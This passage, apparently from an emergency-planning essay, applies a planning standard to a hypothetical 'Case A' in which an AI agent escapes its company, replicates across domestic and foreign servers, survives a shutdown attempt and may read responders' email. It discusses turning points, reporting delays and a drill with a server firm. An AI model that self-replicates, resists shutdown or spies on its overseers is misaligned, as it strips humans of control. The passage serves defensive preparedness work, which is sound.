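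Planners then describe how the event develops, from a hidden phase through an outbreak to its end, and mark the turning points. For Case A, these might be the first copy outside the company, the first sighting by a server firm, the first copy abroad and the first failed attempt to shut the agent down. The standard's sample form has fields for expected deaths, evacuations and pollution. All of these would be zero for Case A, so an official reviewing many scenarios might take it for a minor one.

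The checks on the resulting plan are more useful. Planners must ask whether each task can be finished in the time available, whether different plans agree on how command passes upwards, and what responders will do if communications fail. All three questions would be hard to answer in Case A. If the copies doubled every six hours, planners could see before any emergency that a twelve-hour reporting chain would be too slow. Responders might also have to stop using their own email, because the agent could be reading it.

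An exercise could begin with a call from a server firm in another province about a customer it cannot identify. The organisers would not tell the Hangzhou company that the customer was its own agent. They could then measure how long the two reports took to reach the same office, and how long someone there took to give an order that both provinces accepted.
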